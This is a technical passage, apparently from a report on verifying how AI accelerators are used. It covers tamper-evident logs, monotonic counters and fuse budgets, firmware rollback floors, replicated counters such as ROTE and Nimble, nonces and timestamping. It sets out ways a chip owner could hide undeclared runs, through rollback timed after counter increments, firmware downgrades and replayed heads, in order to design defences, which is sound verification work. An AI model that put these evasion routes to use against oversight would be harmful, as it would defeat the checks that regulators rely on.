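The truncation flaw (CVE-2023-31438) came from journald's rules for when to write a seal. Journald wrote no seals for periods without entries, so a truncated log looked like the log of a quiet machine. It also wrote an extra seal when it shut down in the middle of a period. One period could therefore have several seals, and nothing marked the last one, so an attacker could delete the later ones unnoticed.

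Besides sealing the empty periods, Dörre and Ottenhues proposed marking the final seal of each period. After a long suspension, a single seal could record how many periods the machine had skipped. They also found a more serious error in the verification tool, which accepted old entries sealed with a newer key. An intruder with only the current key could therefore rewrite earlier entries, which forward security is supposed to prevent.

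The developers sent "a reply denying that any of the finding was a security vulnerability", according to the catalogue entry reproduced on Debian's *CVE-2023-31438* page. They nevertheless adopted a partial fix in 2023. Debian still lists every version it distributes, from 247 to 259, as vulnerable and unfixed, but rates the problem "unimportant" and notes that the developers dispute it. The page does not mention the partial fix, so readers can't rely on it to judge how much truncation the newer versions still allow.

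The same mistake would be much worse in an accelerator's log. Dörre and Ottenhues point out that empty periods are rare on a Linux machine unless someone suspends it. At Shavit's average of one snapshot every ten days, a chip with 15-minute periods would have about 960 periods per snapshot, almost all of them empty. A verifier that allowed unsealed periods would have to accept nearly any deletion. Sealing every period would take about 1.1 megabytes a year, at 32 bytes for each of roughly 35,000 seals, or no extra space if the chip folds the seals into a running value. But a chip that has been switched off cannot count the periods it missed, so it would need a source of time that its owner cannot change.

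### Entries lost before they are protected

All of these schemes protect an entry only from the moment the machine tags it. *Logging to the Danger Zone* (Paccagnella, Liao and colleagues, 2020) showed that this can be too late. As Hoang, Wu and Yuan explain in *Faster Yet Safer*, when something happens on a Linux machine, the kernel, the core of the operating system, writes a message and places it in a queue. A separate program later tags the message and stores it. The delay grows when the machine is busy. An intruder who gains full control during the delay can alter the record of the break-in before it is tagged. According to Hoang and colleagues, this attack defeated every secure logging system then available for Linux.

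Some audit systems protect log entries in batches, sometimes after tens of seconds, because protecting each entry immediately slows the machine. *HardLog*, a system by Ahmad, Lee and Peinado, shortens this delay by adding a separate device. The device stores the most important entries immediately, while the machine waits, and the rest within 15 milliseconds.

Paccagnella and colleagues proposed a different defence, KennyLoggings, in which the kernel tags each message before it enters the queue. This slowed programs that write many log messages by 8% to 11%. On machines running many tasks at once, requests to the kernel took 40% to 53% longer. KennyLoggings also kept a separate tag for each message, so it needed an extra measure against truncation. Its designers suggested that an administrator ask the machine to tag a known message just before each audit, so that a log that didn't end with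 that message could be recognised as incomplete.

Hoang and colleagues built a faster system, QuickLog2, which also keeps one running value for the whole log. It combines the old value T with the new tag Tᵢ by exclusive-or, an operation that compares two strings bit by bit and takes almost no time:

T ← T ⊕ Tᵢ

Exclusive-or gives the same result in any order, so by itself it would not reveal that someone rearranged the entries. QuickLog2 avoids this problem by using a new key for every message, which ties each tag to its position. It protects a 256-byte message in 205 nanoseconds, compared with 362 for KennyLoggings. At that speed, an accelerator could tag a record of every kernel it runs. But a verifier with the starting secret could also forge the log, as in Ma and Tsudik's MAC version.

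A verifier of AI chips needs to know who controls the component that applies the tag. KennyLoggings and QuickLog2 run inside the host computer's kernel and assume that the kernel is trustworthy until the break-in. But the owner of an AI data center chooses the kernel and can replace it before the log begins. If an unprotected record passes through the host, even for a microsecond, the owner can keep it from reaching the log without having to win a race against the logging program.

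Shavit's design mostly avoids this gap because the firmware does the hashing on the chip. If the firmware also adds the hash to the chain before it lets the chip resume, the owner cannot drop the entry between those two steps. A design that relied on the host's software to report kernels or network traffic would have the same gap as Linux, and the gap would always be open.

Protecting entries faster also doesn't help with events that never produce an entry. Gandhi, Banerjee and colleagues (2023) concluded in *Rethinking System Audit Architectures for High Event Coverage and Synchronous Log Availability* that the newer audit systems don't record enough for an investigator to reconstruct an attack, because their logging is too inefficient to produce entries for the vast majority of attack events. Accelerator logs would have gaps by design. Shavit's random snapshots cover only a few moments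 in each month of work, so a prover whose undeclared run fell between snapshots would have no entry to delete.

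## Restoring an old state, and monotonic counters

Restoring a chip to an earlier state brings back its old keys, hash and entry count together, so the chip can detect the rollback only by comparing that state with something its owner could not restore. This is usually a monotonic counter, a number that the hardware can increase but never decrease.

### Why a restart hides a rollback

A running device keeps some data in working memory, which loses its contents when the power goes off, and the rest in storage, which keeps them. Chu and colleagues use this difference to separate two kinds of rollback. In an online attack, the attacker swaps the stored data while the device is running, whereas an offline attacker shuts the device down first.

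Firmware can detect the online attack. Suppose the chip in the six-entry example has just written entry 6 and holds h₆ in its working memory. If the owner then replaces the stored log with a copy from 11:00, the firmware will recompute the chain when it next reads the log and get h₃, which does not match h₆.

If the owner cuts the power before making the swap, h₆ is lost from working memory. When the firmware restarts, it has to read the latest hash from storage, where it finds h₃ and three matching entries, exactly as it would after a power failure shortly after 11:00. Chockler and Gotsman describe this as a general limit of TEEs, which protect a program only while it is running. The limit is a particular problem for AI chips, because the prover runs the data center and can switch off the power at any time.

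### The counter protocol

The remedy is to tie each stored state to a value of the counter. When the firmware adds an entry, it takes four steps:

1. It computes the new hash hₙ and reads the counter, which stands at c.
2. It writes hₙ, n and the number c + 1 to storage, with a signature or MAC made with a key that the owner cannot use.
3. It raises the hardware counter to c + 1.
4. It lets the chip resume work. From now on it can issue the signed head (hₙ, n, c + 1).

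At start-up, the firmware verifies the signature on the stored state and compares the number in it with the counter. If they are equal, the state is the latest one. If the stored number is lower, someone has restored an old copy and the firmware refuses to continue. A crash between steps 2 and 3 also leaves the numbers unequal, but then the stored number is higher.

In the example, suppose the counter began at zero and rose with every entry, so it stands at 6 after 14:00. The prover wants to erase run B, so it cuts the power and restores the state from after entry 3. That state carries the number 3, and the firmware rejects it. If the prover changes the 3 to a 6, the signature no longer matches. The firmware will accept only the state from after entry 6, whose hash includes run B. The prover can leave the chip switched off, but then it loses the use of the chip and must explain the fault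 to the inspector.

The same check protects the link between boot sessions. A chip can leave a session's last hash in ordinary storage while powered off, because the counter will expose an outdated copy when the next session starts. The counter does not stop the prover from sending the inspector an old signed head, such as (h₄, 4, 4). To detect this, the inspector needs a reading from the chip itself, with a nonce to show that the reading is current.

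*CRISP* (Hartono, Brito and Fetzer, 2024) builds the start-up check into a system that runs ordinary programs inside Intel SGX, a TEE that protects individual programs. If the counter is ahead of the stored number, the program halts. The operator must then restore the correct state, or delete it and start over with a new counter. Starting over is reasonable for a database with a backup, but for a log it amounts to total deletion. An accelerator should allow it only with the verifier's consent, or at least make the new start visible in every later head.

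Some systems keep the latest hash in protected memory instead of a counter. *Nimble* (Angel, Basu and colleagues) describes an example of each approach. Memoir stores the end of a hash chain in the protected memory of a security chip, and Ariadne uses a counter in similar memory. A stored hash identifies the state exactly, but the memory must let the right party, and nobody else, rewrite it. A counter only has to go up, so designers can build one from parts that can change only once.

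### Where the counter can be kept

Researchers have tested or proposed four places for a counter:

- **One-time fuses** are tiny elements inside a chip that the chip can switch permanently from 0 to 1.
- **A trusted platform module (TPM)** is a separate security chip found on many motherboards.
- **A replay-protected memory block (RPMB)** is a section of a flash storage chip. It accepts a write only if the request carries a valid MAC and the right count.
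- **The SGX counter service** was a feature that Intel once offered to programs running in SGX.

| Place | Time to raise the counter | Time to read it | Limit on increments |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGX counter service | 80–250 ms | 60–140 ms | About 1.05 million |
| TPM | About 25 ms | About 15 ms | 300,000 to 1.4 million |
| RPMB | About 20 ms | About 4 ms | 2³² − 1, or about 4.3 billion |
| One-time fuses | No comparable figure | No comparable figure | One per fuse |

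The SGX figures come from Matetic, Ahmed and colleagues (2017), in *ROTE*, and the TPM and RPMB figures from Hartono and colleagues. Other measurements differ. Brandenburger and colleagues needed 60 milliseconds to raise an SGX counter. *Trust Management as a Service* (2020) reports 13 increments a second for SGX and about ten a second for TPMs, which would mean about 100 milliseconds per TPM increment rather than 25. None of these counters suits a busy database. A program that raised its SGX counter every 250 milliseconds would wear out the memory in about three days, while at one increment a minute the memory would last two years.

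Counter speed and wear hardly matter for Shavit's snapshots. A chip that makes an entry every ten days would lose at most a quarter of a second each time, and a million writes would outlast any hardware. The detailed logs that Petrie and Aarne describe need much more frequent writes. A chip that raised a counter for every kernel, at ten kernels a second, would use up a million writes in little more than a day. An RPMB would last more than 13 years at that rate, but the chip would spend a fifth of its time waiting for the counter unless it grouped the entries.

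Protecting the counters from the computer's owner is the harder requirement. Intel kept the SGX counters outside the processor, in flash memory that the computer's start-up software also used. Matetic and colleagues found that reinstalling Intel's platform software or removing a battery from the motherboard deleted every counter. Intel had designed the service to protect computer owners from malicious software, but a prover would own the computer and could delete the counters in either way.

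TPMs and RPMBs are also separate parts, so an owner might try to replace one with another that holds a lower number. Hartono and colleagues assume that a trusted party sets up the counter and ties it to a key, so the program would notice a replacement. In an AI data center, the manufacturer or the verifier would have to do this pairing before the prover took delivery. Fuses inside the accelerator need no pairing and have no cable or battery for the owner to reach, so the owner would have to attack the chip itself.

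One counter can also protect many logs. *Trust Management as a Service* presents PALÆMON, a service that keeps the latest hashes of many programs' files and uses the hardware counter to protect its own state. An attacker would have to roll back that counter to roll back any of the programs. Servers usually hold several accelerators, so a single well-protected counter could serve all of them, provided the prover could not interfere with messages between the accelerators and the device holding the counter.

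### A budget of 100 fuses

Existing AI chips may already have a small counter that is suitable. Petrie inferred that the H100 has memory that survives power loss and that the owner cannot rewrite, because its firmware rollback protection needs such memory. Petrie guessed that a chip might have "10s or 100s" of spare fuse bits for recording used licenses, but said it was unclear how much space the H100 has left.

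A fuse counter uses at least one fuse for every increment, because each increment has to change at least one fuse and a burned fuse cannot be restored. A counter with 100 fuses therefore allows at most 100 increments in any notation. Ordinary binary notation does not work, because going from 3 (011) to 4 (100) would mean changing two ones back to zeros. The counter's value is instead the number of fuses burned, as in a tally.

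Chip designers also keep spare copies of counter bits, which can leave fewer fuses for counting. Caliptra is an open design for the security block inside data-center processors, GPUs and storage devices, and was founded by AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, according to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025). Its designers recommend burning three fuses for every bit of a version counter and treating the bit as set if any of the three reads as burned, because a fuse is far more likely to get stuck at 0 than to turn into a 1 by itself. If the spares had to come from the 100 free fuses, the counter would allow only 33 increments.

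| When the chip raises the counter | 100 increments last | 33 increments last | Entries exposed to a rollback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once a month | About 8 years | Under 3 years | Up to a month's |
| At every snapshot, on average every ten days | 1,000 days | 330 days | None once the counter has risen |
| Once a day | 100 days | 33 days | Up to a day's |

If a chip made an entry every hour, as in the example log, and raised the counter each time, it would use up 100 fuses in just over four days.

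A chip can use fewer increments by adding several entries between them, but those entries are unprotected until the next increment. If the example chip raised its counter only after every third entry, the counter would go to 1 after entry 3 and to 2 after entry 6. At 13:30 the log would contain both entries from run B, but the counter would still be at 1. The prover could restore the state from after entry 3, which also carries the number 1, and the firmware would accept it. After 14:00 the counter would be at 2, and the firmware would reject the same copy. The prover would therefore do its undeclared work just after an increment and roll the chip back before the next.

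On a real chip with snapshots every ten days, incrementing the counter monthly would leave a month's record, about three entries, exposed to rollback. The chip's 100 fuses would last less than three years if the counter incremented at every snapshot, or eight years if it incremented monthly, which would leave a gap large enough to hide a month of work. Firmware could narrow the gap by incrementing the counter at unpredictable times, but a prover that could read the counter after each increment would still know when the next window for rollback had opened.

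Database designers accept the same compromise because their gaps are short. *Authenticated Key-Value Stores with Hardware Enclaves* (2019) lets the administrator choose how much data the system writes before it updates the counter. CRISP confirms each write to the program immediately and raises the counter later, once per batch. A program that must avoid the risk, such as one about to confirm a payment, can make CRISP wait until the counter has caught up. An accelerator could use a similar rule and sign a head only after the counter covers every entry in it. A rollback could then never leave two conflicting signed heads, though it could still remove entries that no signed head covered yet.

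Raising the counter once per boot would also save fuses, and any copy from before the latest restart would fail the check. But states within one session would have the same counter value, so the prover could cut the power and return to any of them. AI chips may run for months between restarts, so a session could contain many log entries.

The fuse counters that manufacturers have documented in detail would need changes before they could protect a log, because they rise only during start-up. According to CHIPS Alliance's *Security Version Number (SVN) Anti-Rollback Specification*, only Caliptra's permanent start-up code burns version fuses, and it does so before any replaceable firmware runs. NVIDIA's *Ratcheting*, which documents the version counter on one of its automotive chips, describes locking the fuses at the end of start-up to "prevent malicious over-ratcheting", in which an attacker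 burns them all. That chip also checks its voltage and temperature before burning a fuse and, if they are unsuitable, continues without burning it and tries again at the next boot. The prover controls the power supply and cooling and could use this rule to keep a log counter from rising, so the chip would instead have to do no work until the counter had risen.

Designers also have to decide what happens when the fuses run out. Caliptra keeps enforcing the highest number it can record, which is sensible for firmware versions. But a chip whose log counter was stuck at 100 would accept every later state numbered 100, so it would have to stop or get another form of protection from the verifier. It would also need to limit how often the prover could trigger increments, or the prover could deliberately use up the fuses.

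### Rolling back the firmware

A verifier also needs the chip to reject old firmware, which might lack logging code or have a flaw that lets the owner skip entries. The manufacturer's signature on old firmware stays valid, so secure boot alone would let it run.

To prevent this, manufacturers give each firmware release a version number and store on the chip the lowest version it will accept. This minimum can be raised but not lowered, and at start-up the chip refuses any release below it. On NVIDIA's automotive chip, the minimum is the sum of a number set at the factory and a number that can rise later. The second number is counted with 16 or 32 fuses, depending on the component. Caliptra reserves 128 bits for the version of its main firmware.

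Installing a new release does not by itself raise the floor. In Caliptra, a release might be version 10 and set the floor at 7, so that the owner can go back to versions 7, 8 and 9. Owners want this freedom in case an update causes problems, and a manufacturer that raises the floor by mistake cannot lower it again. NVIDIA's automotive chip stores two copies of its start-up software and uses the lower of their two versions when it raises the floor, so an old release in the spare copy keeps the floor down. The customer also has to opt in before the floor can rise in the field, and only software enforces that choice.

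Public information about data-center accelerators is much thinner:

- The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* explains that a security processor inside NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs starts from permanent code and verifies the signature on the next stage. (The H100 is a Hopper GPU, and Blackwell is the generation after it.) The page describes no version counter.
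- According to NVIDIA's *Introduction of Alternate Ampere PCIe Products Without CEC*, some boards from the generation before the H100 came without an external security chip because of a shortage. They kept firmware rollback protection, but lost firmware attestation. Such a board could refuse old firmware but could not prove to a distant verifier which firmware it was running.
- NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* warns customers who use its Secure AI features with Hopper firmware 1.8.0 or later that going back to 1.7.1 or earlier "is not supported". This could mean that the hardware blocks the old versions or only that NVIDIA will not help customers who install them.
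- NVIDIA's *Trusted Computing Solutions Release Notes* make 1.8.0 the minimum for one confidential-computing mode on the H100 and H200. A customer can enforce that minimum by refusing to send data to an older chip, but a prover that runs its own workloads is its own customer.
- AMD (2025) provides a tool for its MI200 accelerators that can return the firmware to any of several earlier releases at the owner's request.

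A verifier could not learn from these documents how many fuses are free or whether a log could use them. The manufacturers would have to supply that information, and the verifier would have to find a way to check it.

A prover could exploit a low floor without altering the log. Suppose a chip runs an old release with no logging code from January to June, and the prover installs the logging release the day before an inspection in July. The chip's attestation correctly shows the new firmware. The log is valid and its counter matches, because the old firmware never used either. The only sign is a gap from January to June, which the prover can explain by claiming the chip was switched off.

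To prevent this, the verifier needs to know both the version now running and the floor. Petrie recommends that the manufacturer raise the floor at the factory before selling new chips, that owners of existing chips raise it when they first install the new firmware, and that the chip include the floor in its attestation. A high floor in July shows only that the old release cannot run from July onward, since the prover could have raised the floor the day before. The verifier therefore has to confirm the floor when monitoring begins, after which the prover cannot go back to firmware that lacks logging.

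The problem returns whenever someone finds a flaw in a logging release. As Petrie notes, a chip last updated before the fix can keep running the flawed release indefinitely. A prover could exploit the flaw for months and update just before each inspection. The verifier would need to set a deadline for raising the floor, collect proof of the new floor from each chip soon after the deadline rather than at the next scheduled visit, and treat logs from the flawed release with suspicion. The verifier should also ask about Caliptra's "disable" fuse, which is meant for development devices and permanently turns off rollback protection once burned.

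### Counters kept by a group of machines

A program can avoid slow or scarce hardware counters by storing its latest counter value on other machines. Matetic and colleagues built ROTE to replace the SGX counters in this way. When a protected program saves a new state, it sends the new counter value to protected programs on several other machines and waits for enough of them to confirm it. When it restarts, it gets the latest value from the group and rejects any saved state with a lower value.

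The group has to remember the value even if some machines are unreachable and others have fallen under the attacker's control. ROTE's rule for the size of the group is

n = f + 2u + 1

where f is the number of machines that the attacker may control and u the number that may be unreachable at any time. The program waits for n − u replies, both when it saves a value and when it asks for one.

For example, a group that tolerates one machine of each kind needs 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 members, and the program waits for three replies. Any two sets of three machines out of the four have at least two machines in common. The attacker controls at most one of those two, so at least one honest machine has the latest value and will report it. On a fast local network, the exchange added only one or two milliseconds to each saved state, compared with 80 to 250 for the SGX counter. It also causes no wear, because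 the machines keep the numbers in working memory. When Matetic and colleagues spread the group across distant sites, the exchange took hundreds of milliseconds, which would still be acceptable for a chip that makes an entry every ten days.

ROTE has no procedure for replacing a machine that fails, which would be a problem in a large data center, where machines fail all the time. Nimble, which Angel and colleagues designed for cloud companies, adds a replacement procedure. Its helper programs, called endorsers, each run in a TEE and keep the last hash of every log in working memory. An endorser can add an entry or report the latest one, but it has no command for returning to an earlier one. To read a log, a program sends a nonce and accepts the answer only if a majority of the endorsers have signed the same hash together with that nonce. Any two majorities share at least one endorser, so an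 outdated hash cannot get signatures from a majority.

An endorser that crashes loses its memory and never returns under its old identity. When a group of endorsers is replaced, the old endorsers sign their final state and erase their signing keys. The new ones start work only after checking signatures from a majority of the old group. Angel and colleagues proved the safety of the core protocol with a program verifier, which was practical because the trusted code is only about 2,300 lines.

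In tests with three endorsers, Nimble handled about 50,000 requests a second and usually answered within 3.2 milliseconds. If 100,000 accelerators shared one group of endorsers, each could add an entry every two seconds. With durable cloud storage, the rate fell to about 2,600 additions a second, or one per accelerator every 38 seconds. Taking a snapshot of each accelerator every ten days would add little load, about one entry every nine seconds across all 100,000. Recording every kernel would exceed Nimble's capacity by a factor of 20 unless the accelerators grouped their entries. Replacing the endorsers for 100,000 logs took 0.8 seconds.

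Grouping operations brings back the gap described above. Angel and colleagues connected Nimble to a large file system and recorded the file system's state once every 100 operations, which left tens of milliseconds of work exposed to rollback at full speed. Chu and colleagues later repeated the test without grouping, and throughput fell to fewer than 100 operations a second.

Chu and colleagues built Rollbaccine, which copies the data as well as the counter. It sits beneath the file system and sends every disk write to at least one backup machine. Programs already mark the writes that must survive a crash, so Rollbaccine makes programs wait only for those and copies the rest in the background. It reduced speed by at most 19% in most tests, but it cut throughput by 71% in a mail-server test that constantly forces data to disk. For operations that write data, Rollbaccine was 208 times faster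 than Nimble without grouping.

A counter, ROTE and Nimble can all reveal a rollback, but none of them necessarily keeps the missing entries. If the prover destroyed entries 4 and 5, the inspector would know that something was gone but would not have w₄ and w₅ to ask about. Rollbaccine would restore them from its backup copy. In a recovery test, it checked a 600-gigabyte disk in about six and a half minutes and repaired the part that the researchers had overwritten. The log would still have to mark each entry as one that must survive a crash. Otherwise the prover could cut the power before the entry reached the backup, and the entry would be lost without any rollback.

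### When one prover owns the whole group

All three systems assume that no single attacker can compromise the whole group at once, but the prover in an AI agreement owns the building and every machine in it. Separate locations do not help if they have the same owner. Angel and colleagues placed their endorsers in three different parts of a cloud company's network, which protects against a fire or power failure but not against the company.

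Even a provider that owns all the machines cannot roll back a log unnoticed under Rollbaccine or Nimble. If it shut down every machine in a Rollbaccine group, the TEEs would detect the rollback on restarting and refuse to continue. Nimble would lose its endorsers' memory and could no longer produce signatures that a program would accept. Either attack would cause an outage. Chu and colleagues argue that customers would notice and could take action against the provider, which would discourage it from trying. ROTE has a weaker guarantee, because an attacker can defeat it by resetting every machine in the group to its initial state. That is difficult when the machines belong to many parties but much easier when they share an owner.

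An outage deters a prover less than it deters a cloud company. The prover can blame a power failure and ask the verifier to approve a fresh start from an earlier copy. The verifier would then have to decide whether the failure was real. Angel and colleagues expect customers to approve such restarts after a disaster, and *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (2025) proposes a secure way to carry out and audit deliberate rollbacks.

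A more basic weakness is that these guarantees depend on the TEEs. Angel and colleagues acknowledge that the latest TEEs from Intel, AMD and Amazon cannot withstand an attacker with physical access. ROTE tolerates some compromised processors, but a prover that learns to break one can probably break the others, because they are all the same kind and it has physical access to them all. Adding more of the prover's machines to the group would then add very little security.

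The group needs members that the prover does not own. If the prover controls f machines, ROTE's formula gives the number of outside machines needed as n − f = 2u + 1, however large f is, where u is the number of machines that may be unreachable at once. If one machine at a time may be unreachable, three outside machines are enough, and they could belong to the verifier and to neutral countries. With no allowance for outages, one outside machine would be enough, and the arrangement would be almost the same as Shavit's central server. The prover could tell its own machines not to answer, but that would only stop its own chips from recording their work.

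These outside machines can store the latest counter value only if the chips can reach them. A secure data center with no outside connection would have to rely on the counters inside its chips and any record of their values that the inspector took away after the last visit.

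## Replaying valid entries, and proofs of freshness and time

Once a signed entry, head or attestation has left the chip and passed through the prover's host computer, the prover can keep a copy and send it again later. A monotonic counter cannot prevent this. A verifier must check for three kinds of replay, each detectable from a different field in the signed message.

The prover might present an old entry as a new one. Suppose the chip in the six-entry example signs each snapshot separately and sends it through the host to the verifier's server. At noon, while run B is in memory, the prover discards the new message and resends the one from 11:00, which contains w₃. If every signed message includes a sequence number, the server receives number 3 again instead of number 4. The number also distinguishes a replay from an honest repetition. If the chip sat idle from 11:00 to noon, it would hold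 the same weights at both times, so entries 3 and 4 would have the same content but different numbers.

The prover might also present one chip's entry as another's. For example, it could replace a busy chip's entry 4 with a harmless entry 4 from an idle chip in the same server. To prevent this, each chip needs its own signing key, and the verifier needs a list that matches every public key to a serial number. The idle chip's signature then fails under the busy chip's public key. The prover must not be able to add to the list, or it could register a key that it controls. If all chips shared one key, the signed message would have to contain a device number, and anyone who extracted the key from one chip could sign for all the others.

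The prover might also answer a new question with an old reply, for example by resending (h₄, 4) at 14:00. Checking the key and the entry number won't reveal the attack, because both are genuine. The verifier has to include a nonce in the question and require it in the reply.

| Replay | Field that exposes it | What the verifier has to keep |
|---|---|---|
| An old entry presented as new | Sequence number | The last number it accepted from each chip |
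| One chip's entry presented as another's | Signature from a key unique to the chip | A list of public keys and serial numbers |
| An old reply to a new question | Nonce | The nonces that are still unanswered |

### A nonce exchange, message by message

Suppose an inspector questions the example chip just after entry 6.

1. The inspector's computer generates N, a random number of 128 bits. It stores N with the chip's serial number and the time on its own clock, 14:05:00.
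2. The computer sends N to the prover's host, which passes it to the chip.
3. The chip's firmware reads the latest hash, the entry number and the hardware counter, and signs them together with N. The signed message is (N, h₆, 6, 6).
4. The host sends the signed message back. It arrives at 14:05:02 by the inspector's clock.
5. The inspector's computer checks that N is still unanswered, that the signature matches this chip's public key and that the reply came within the time limit. It then strikes N off the list, so that no later message can use it.

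The head that the prover saved at 12:00 fails the last step because it does not contain N. Nobody knew N before 14:05:00, so the chip must have signed after that.

The data that the chip signed may be much older than the signature. The IETF's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, also known as RFC 9334, comes from the body that sets technical standards for the internet. It gives a check for the age of the data as well:

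(time received − time sent) + (time signed − time created) < limit

The verifier measures the first difference on its own clock and the chip measures the second on its clock, so the two clocks don't have to agree on the time of day. In the example, the reply took two seconds, so if the chip reports that its latest entry was 301 seconds old at signing, the entry is at most 303 seconds old when the reply arrives. The verifier has to trust the chip to count seconds correctly.

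A nonce must be unpredictable as well as new. If the inspector used the date and hour as the nonce, the prover could send the chip the nonce for 14:00 at 11:30, before run B began. It could store the signed reply, which would contain (h₃, 3), and hand it over at 14:00. If nonces are random, the chip can answer any number of queries without checking who sent them, because none of the replies the prover collects in advance will contain the nonce that the inspector later chooses.

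A nonce also does not expose a rollback, which only the hardware counter would prevent. If the prover had restored the chip to its 11:00 state, the chip would sign N together with (h₃, 3) and the reply would pass every check.

### Licenses that an owner cannot reuse

In Petrie's licensing designs, an AI chip needs a regulator's permission to run, and replaying an old license would give the chip's owner computing time the regulator hadn't permitted. In the 2024 design, a license is a small signed file containing a device number, a license number and an allowance of clock cycles. The chip accepts a license only if the device number matches its own and the license number is higher than any it has used. The device number stops an owner from running thousands of chips on one license. The license number prevents reuse unless the owner restores an earlier signed copy of the chip's record of used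 licenses.

Petrie's alternative, a request containing fresh random data, does not depend on a stored record. The chip generates a new request each time it starts and begins work when it receives the regulator's signed answer. It needs the random data only until then, so it can keep the data in working memory. If the owner cuts the power, the chip loses that request and generates a new one that no earlier answer matches.

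*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building this exchange into the hardware. Each accelerator would contain thousands of small circuits called security blocks. Each block generates a 128-bit nonce and stops an essential operation, such as routing data, unless it receives a license for that nonce. The block's usage allowance resets to zero whenever the chip loses power.

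The nonces have to be long because an owner could otherwise restart a block until it generated a nonce that matched a saved license. With 32-bit nonces and a million saved licenses, this would take about 4,300 restarts on average. With 128-bit nonces, Petrie puts the chance of a match at about 10⁻²⁵, even after 36 trillion licenses.

Random number generators are hard to check, so Petrie suggests that some blocks could instead form each nonce from a block number and a count of the licenses used. The block would store the count in antifuses, which can be switched only once. Daily licenses for five years would need about 2,000 antifuses. These nonces never repeat, but an owner can predict them, unlike random nonces. Since the blocks do not sign their requests, the owner could therefore apply today for next month's licenses and stockpile them, unless the regulator kept its own count.

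An owner can withhold a log reply more easily than a license request, because a missing reply only arouses suspicion, while an owner who doesn't send the license request loses the use of the chip.

### Nonces, synchronized clocks and epoch identifiers

*Freshness for Remote Attestation in Certificate Management Protocols* (Tschofenig, Brockhaus and colleagues, 2026) states that current attestation technology commonly relies on nonces. The IETF's architecture document compares nonces with two alternatives.

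With synchronized clocks, the device signs the current time along with its data, and the verifier compares that time with its own clock. The verifier doesn't have to send a challenge first, so the device can produce dated evidence while offline. But the device needs a clock that its owner cannot change, and the IETF points out that in many TEEs the only clock is outside the protected area.

With epoch identifiers, a distributor sends the same new value to all devices and verifiers at regular intervals. Each device includes the latest value in its messages, and the verifier checks that the value is current. A message in transit when the value changes would fail this check, so verifiers normally accept the last few values. Suppose the identifiers change every hour and the verifier accepts the latest two. A head that the chip signed at 11:05, with three entries, would pass until 13:00, an hour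 after run B began.

| Method | What the chip needs | What the verifier needs | Main weakness when the prover controls the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronized clocks | A clock its owner cannot change | A clock | The prover may interfere with the chip's clock or the messages that set it |
| Nonces | No clock | A clock, a source of random numbers and a way to reach the chip | The prover can delay or block the exchange |
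| Epoch identifiers | A way to receive the identifiers | The recent identifiers | The prover can delay or block the identifiers |

A prover that keeps new identifiers from its chips gains little, since the verifier will reject their messages as out of date. The danger is greater if the verifier's equipment is in the prover's data center and receives identifiers over the prover's network. The prover could then keep both the chip and the equipment on the same old identifier, and an old head would look current. The IETF recommends a channel that authenticates the identifiers and reveals missing or reordered ones, but acknowledges that this does not prevent delay.

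Epoch identifiers also spare the verifier from storing a separate nonce for each device, though this saves little here because nonces for 100,000 accelerators would take up only 1.6 megabytes. More usefully, they require communication in only one direction, so a data center that lets no data out could still receive identifiers from outside and put them in its log entries for an inspector to read months later.

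### Timestamps from an outside party

A nonce proves freshness only to the verifier that chose it. If a second government sees the reply a year later, it cannot tell whether the inspector chose the nonce at 14:05 or gave it to the prover the week before. Evidence for other parties needs a date from someone they all trust, or one that nobody could have faked.

*Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001), usually called RFC 3161, sets out the standard timestamping method. The host sends the hash of a signed head to a timestamping authority. The authority adds the time, a serial number and optionally a margin of error, signs the result and returns it as a token. The token shows that the head existed before the stated time plus the margin. The authority sees only a hash, so it learns nothing about the log's contents.

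An authority that colludes with the prover could sign a false date. A thief with its signing key could do the same, and every token made with that key would then be suspect. Adams and colleagues suggest getting tokens from two authorities. Haber and Stornetta (1991), in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, had already found a way to make backdating very difficult even for the timestamping service itself. The service links its certificates into a chain:

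Cₙ = (n, tₙ, IDₙ, yₙ, Lₙ)

Lₙ = (tₙ₋₁, IDₙ₋₁, yₙ₋₁, H(Lₙ₋₁))

Cₙ is the nth certificate, tₙ is the time, IDₙ is the client, yₙ is the hash that the client submitted, and Lₙ is the link to the previous certificate. The service signs Cₙ and later sends the client the identity of the next certificate's recipient.

Suppose the service issued certificate 501 at 10:59 and certificate 502 at 11:02, to two unrelated companies. That afternoon, the prover asks the service to certify a false log head as of 11:00. Certificate 502 contains the hash from 501, and the company that received 502 has a signed copy. To insert the false head between them, the service would have to find two inputs with the same hash. The service also cannot prepare certificates for a future date, because they would have to contain requests it has not yet received.

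A challenger who doubts a certificate can ask the next client for theirs, then the client after that, and so on. Haber and Stornetta say the only remaining fraud is to invent a chain of certificates longer than the most suspicious challenger would check. A government could try this if it ran the service and many of the clients were its own companies. Haber and Stornetta's other scheme has no central service. The hash selects k witnesses at random from a large pool, and each of them signs the time. If half the pool were corrupt, a forger would need about 2ᵏ attempts to draw only corrupt witnesses. This would be impractical with 64 witnesses, but a dozen states in an agreement could not supply 64 independent ones.

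Publishing a hash widely is simpler. Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992), in *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping*, combine hashes in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, until one hash remains. Printing that hash in a newspaper puts copies in libraries around the world, where nobody could alter them all. The owner of a head can later prove that it contributed to the published hash with only the other hash from each pairing that led from the head to the published hash. For 100,000 accelerators, each chip's proof would contain 17 hashes, or 544 bytes, and one published hash a day would date all their logs.

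Logs may have to serve as evidence for longer than today's cryptography remains secure. Bayer and colleagues recommend timestamping the document together with its old certificate before anyone breaks the old method. The 1991 paper suggested renewing only the certificate, which fails if the weakness is in the hash function used for the document.

### Dating an entry from both sides

A timestamp shows that an entry existed by a certain time. To show that it was created after a certain time, Bayer and colleagues explain, the entry must contain something that nobody could have predicted before then. A photograph of a hostage holding the day's newspaper similarly shows that it was not taken earlier. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes a new random number every minute, which could be included in log entries for this purpose. Another government might suspect that US officials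 know the numbers in advance, so the firmware could hash together values from several countries. The result would be unpredictable as long as at least one of the values was.

Entry 4 of the example log, the first with evidence of run B, can have both kinds of date. Suppose its hash includes a public random value R that came out at 11:58:00:

h₄ = H(h₃, 4, 12:00, w₄, R)

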